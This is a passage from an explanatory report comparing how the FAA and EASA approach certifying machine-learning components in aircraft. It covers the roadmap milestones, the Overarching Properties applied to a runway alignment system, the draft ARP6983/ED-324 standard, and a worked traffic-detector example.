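### The FAA's timetable

The roadmap included dates for policy papers and research. Public documents give only a partial picture of whether the FAA met them:

| Planned output | Due | Public evidence by early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft policy statement asking applicants to disclose their use of AI | Late 2024 | Unconfirmed |
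| Draft memo listing points for the FAA and applicants to discuss | Late 2024 | Unconfirmed |
| Collection of the types of aberrant behaviour in learned AI | Late 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| Assessment of testing complete systems as black boxes | Late 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| Position papers on particular uses of machine learning | Early 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Assessment of numerical methods for analysing models | Mid-2026 | A related report appeared in June 2026 |

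The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no documents on 28 September 2026, so the two drafts due in 2024 were not open for comment that day. The FAA may have issued them earlier or shared them only with applicants.

The related research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), evaluates ways to verify and validate learned functions. The research ran from September 2021 to September 2024, mostly before the roadmap existed, so it may not be the study the FAA had planned. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) provides principles and terms for automation in general but was not one of the roadmap's milestones.

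The research on aberrant behaviour matters most for failures of learning. The FAA wanted a collection of the unexpected ways learned systems behave, so that designers could allow for them. This would help engineers fill in the missing causes in their failure tables. Designers of the next system could use known cases, such as TaxiNet mistaking a side stripe for the centreline, to decide what to test, but not to estimate how often the same thing would happen in their own network.

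### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The FAA and NASA are also considering a more general test, called the *Overarching Properties*, for software that existing standards do not fit. Michael Holloway of NASA defined the three properties. *Intent* means that the specified behaviour correctly and completely reflects what people want. *Correctness* means that the product behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions. *Innocuity* means that parts of the product that the specification does not require have no unacceptable effects.

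In the FAA-sponsored study of a level A runway alignment system, Paul and colleagues worked out what a designer would have to argue for each property. Their hypothetical aircraft has cameras on its nose and both wings. Each camera feeds its own subsystem, made up of a network and a filter that rejects unusual images. A flight management system combines the three networks' estimates of position and heading. The July 2026 report is research and does not represent FAA policy.

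Intent depends partly on the training data, because the data take the place of detailed requirements. The researchers used simulated taxiing images that others had collected in different light, and compared networks by their mean squared error, summed over both outputs. A network trained only on morning images had an error of 2.3 in the morning and 103 at night, while one trained on all the conditions had errors of 3.2 and 15.7. If the aircraft is meant to land at night, the specification must include night and state how large an error is acceptable then. The study's example requirements say that the network must compute the angle to the centreline, but they set no tolerance, so a very inaccurate network could formally comply.

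To establish correctness, the developers show that the network meets its requirements, first after training and again on the aircraft's computer. Paul and colleagues require separate data for development and for this final check, so that neither team can tune its work to the other's data. They consider the risk of undue influence low if the two datasets are logically separate, regardless of how they were collected. That is reasonable for influence between teams, but logical separation does not protect against the shared labelling errors described earlier.

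Innocuity is the hardest property to show because engineers cannot identify the unnecessary parts of a network the way they can search a conventional program for unneeded code. Paul and colleagues therefore use a broader test, counting any behaviour of the network that could contribute to a hazard as a failure condition, even a wrong answer to a normal image. The designer must identify each condition and address it through a requirement on the network's subsystem or on the equipment that receives the network's output.

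The second option is necessary because a subsystem with no information beyond its training data often cannot detect its own errors. In the example, the flight management system has to announce a failure when all three position inputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles. If two inputs share an error, they agree, and the system does not have to announce a failure. This could easily happen if the three networks learned from the same faulty data, and the study does not require them to be trained differently.

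The delay could also be too long, because the requirement does not state how long a cycle lasts. With ten cycles a second, an aircraft rolling at 60 metres per second and pointing 2 degrees off course would drift about 2 metres sideways before the announcement. With one cycle a second, it would drift 21 metres at constant speed, almost to the edge of a runway 45 metres wide.

Paul and colleagues present the three cameras only as a simple illustration. They leave several difficult questions open, including how to define an unusual image for the filter, how to test whether a dataset is representative, how to quantify a network's failure probability, and how to detect its failures in operation. They also concede that nobody can normally prove that the list of failure conditions is complete. The properties are a useful structure for an argument, but the example does not provide the difficult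 evidence that the argument needs.

### The joint standard

American and European regulators usually avoid conflicting demands by accepting the same industry standard, as they did with DO-178C for software. For machine learning, the shared standard is supposed to be ARP6983, called ED-324 in Europe. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has worked on the subject since 2019.

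ARP6983 / ED-324 is still a draft. In August 2025, the committee was dealing with about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

The first edition will cover models trained on labelled examples and fixed before use, up to level C. If the safety assessment calls for level B or A, designers cannot use the standard. The activities and documents it requires depend on how serious the system's failures could be. A later edition is to cover more techniques, and EUROCAE plans to publish in June 2027 an analysis of what is missing for reinforcement learning.

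The standard groups the models and the data processing they need into one unit, called a *machine learning constituent*. In Daedalean's traffic detector, this unit would probably include the program that divides each image into tiles, since the network cannot run without it. Paul and colleagues place such processing outside the network's subsystem and verify it separately. Either way, engineers have to make sure that images are processed the same way in training, testing and flight.

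The first edition leaves out information security, although the Aerospace Industries Association asked the committee to cover deliberate attacks in it. EUROCAE plans a separate report on security, also for the end of 2026. Until the committee adds requirements on attacks, a developer could follow the standard fully and still have no specific instructions for handling poisoned data.

The draft also takes a position in the dispute over failure rates. SAE International & EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software, which either qualifies as correct or does not. On the same slide, they say that safety in machine learning means meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. The two statements are compatible if "correct" means that the model meets its error limit. Engineers would still need to work out that limit, as Pai did for the sign detector.

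Both regulators had reservations about the standard when Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote their comparison. EASA worried that it would come too late to support its own rules. The FAA objected that the standard concentrates on how people develop a model and does not adequately cover the model they install. The agency has asked for evidence on six characteristics of the finished model: its precision, its behaviour inside and outside its domain, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to changed inputs, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

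### One traffic detector under both systems

The table applies the general criteria to a hypothetical camera system that shows a pilot nearby aircraft, as Daedalean's does, but leaves every decision to the pilot. In this example, the safety assessment puts the system at level C, and its network stays fixed in flight. The table does not describe terms that any company has agreed to.

| Question | Europe | United States |
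|---|---|---|
| Where do the parties record the criteria? | Certification Review Item or special condition | Issue paper for the project |
| How do they classify the detector? | Level C and AI level 1 | Level C and learned AI |
| Do the data cover the conditions of use? | Verified requirements for completeness and representativeness | Examples across the valid range of inputs |
| How well will it work on new images? | A quantified bound, supported by independent tests | Expected error and level of confidence |
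| How did training produce this model? | A full record from raw data to delivered model | A description of the data and training, as Collins supplied |
| What does the pilot need to understand? | Explanations that suit the pilot's task | Existing human-factors rules for automation |
| How will the company follow it in service? | Recorded data for continuous safety assessment | The aircraft's programme for continued operational safety |

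Much of the evidence would be the same for both regulators. Suppose the company tests the finished detector on 1,000 independent encounters and it misses 50 aircraft. The company can then use the simple bound given earlier for fresh test data to claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true miss rate is below about 9 per cent. EASA could count this towards the required bound on generalisation, and the FAA could use it for expected error and confidence. EASA might also want theoretical analysis of the network, such as a measure of its complexity.

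Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 aircraft were gliders and the detector missed them all. The overall figure would still look acceptable. Both regulators want the data to cover the conditions of use, so under either set of rules an applicant would discover the problem if they had listed gliders as a separate category, but could overlook it if they had not thought of gliders.

American and European rules differ most clearly on the model's history. Developers often start from a network that another company trained on general photographs, and they may be unable to find out which photographs it used. In Europe, they would have to explain how they could trace the model back to its raw data, as required. The FAA emphasises the installed model, which gives them more room to argue from its measured behaviour, though Collins also described the training data. A company selling the detector in both markets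 would be safer training a network from scratch or obtaining the missing records.

The evidence required for the pilot's display could also differ between Europe and the United States. European applicants have to show that the system gives users understandable and relevant information about its results. The small pictures of detected objects on Daedalean's display might help satisfy this. The FAA would mostly assess the same pictures under the rules on automation and crew workload that apply to any display.

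If the detector steered an aircraft without a pilot, missing another aircraft could be catastrophic, so the function would need level A. EASA's initial limits and the first edition of the joint standard would both exclude it. The FAA has stated no such ban, but it wants experience with less critical functions first. In 2024 the FAA thought harmonised methods for highly critical learned functions might be possible in three to five years.

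### Process rules and judging the finished system

One argument for process rules is that some faults, such as backdoors, may not show up in tests of the finished model. A provenance record gives investigators a chance of finding the tampering. Process rules also give applicants a common list of tasks before they spend money on a project, and regulators can check whether they have done them.

A careful process can still produce a bad model, as Daedalean's errors on new runways showed. Records can also show that everyone followed the labelling procedure when the procedure was wrong. Process rules also take a long time to agree on. The joint committee has been working since 2019, and its first edition will still cover only one kind of training.

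An assessment of the finished system tests what will fly. With independent test labels, it can expose errors like the three-pixel offset in the runway example. It can also apply to a network however its developers trained it, so the regulator doesn't need new rules for every technique. The FAA therefore has a good reason to insist on evidence about the installed model.

But at the strictest levels no feasible amount of testing is enough, as Butler and Finelli described. The tests also depend on the quality of their data, so the regulator still has to ask how people collected and labelled the test images. The FAA includes data completeness among its six characteristics, which brings part of the development process back into the assessment. EASA's approach overlaps with the FAA's in that EASA, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training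 environment and to concentrate on the fixed model that goes into the aircraft.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about emphasis, but it can still be expensive, because an applicant may have to prepare two sets of documents and negotiate twice over what counts as enough. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend joint pilot projects, mutual acceptance of findings under the existing EU–US aviation safety agreement, and more detailed published criteria for common uses. In the meantime, they advise companies to develop learned components to meet whichever side's demands are stricter.
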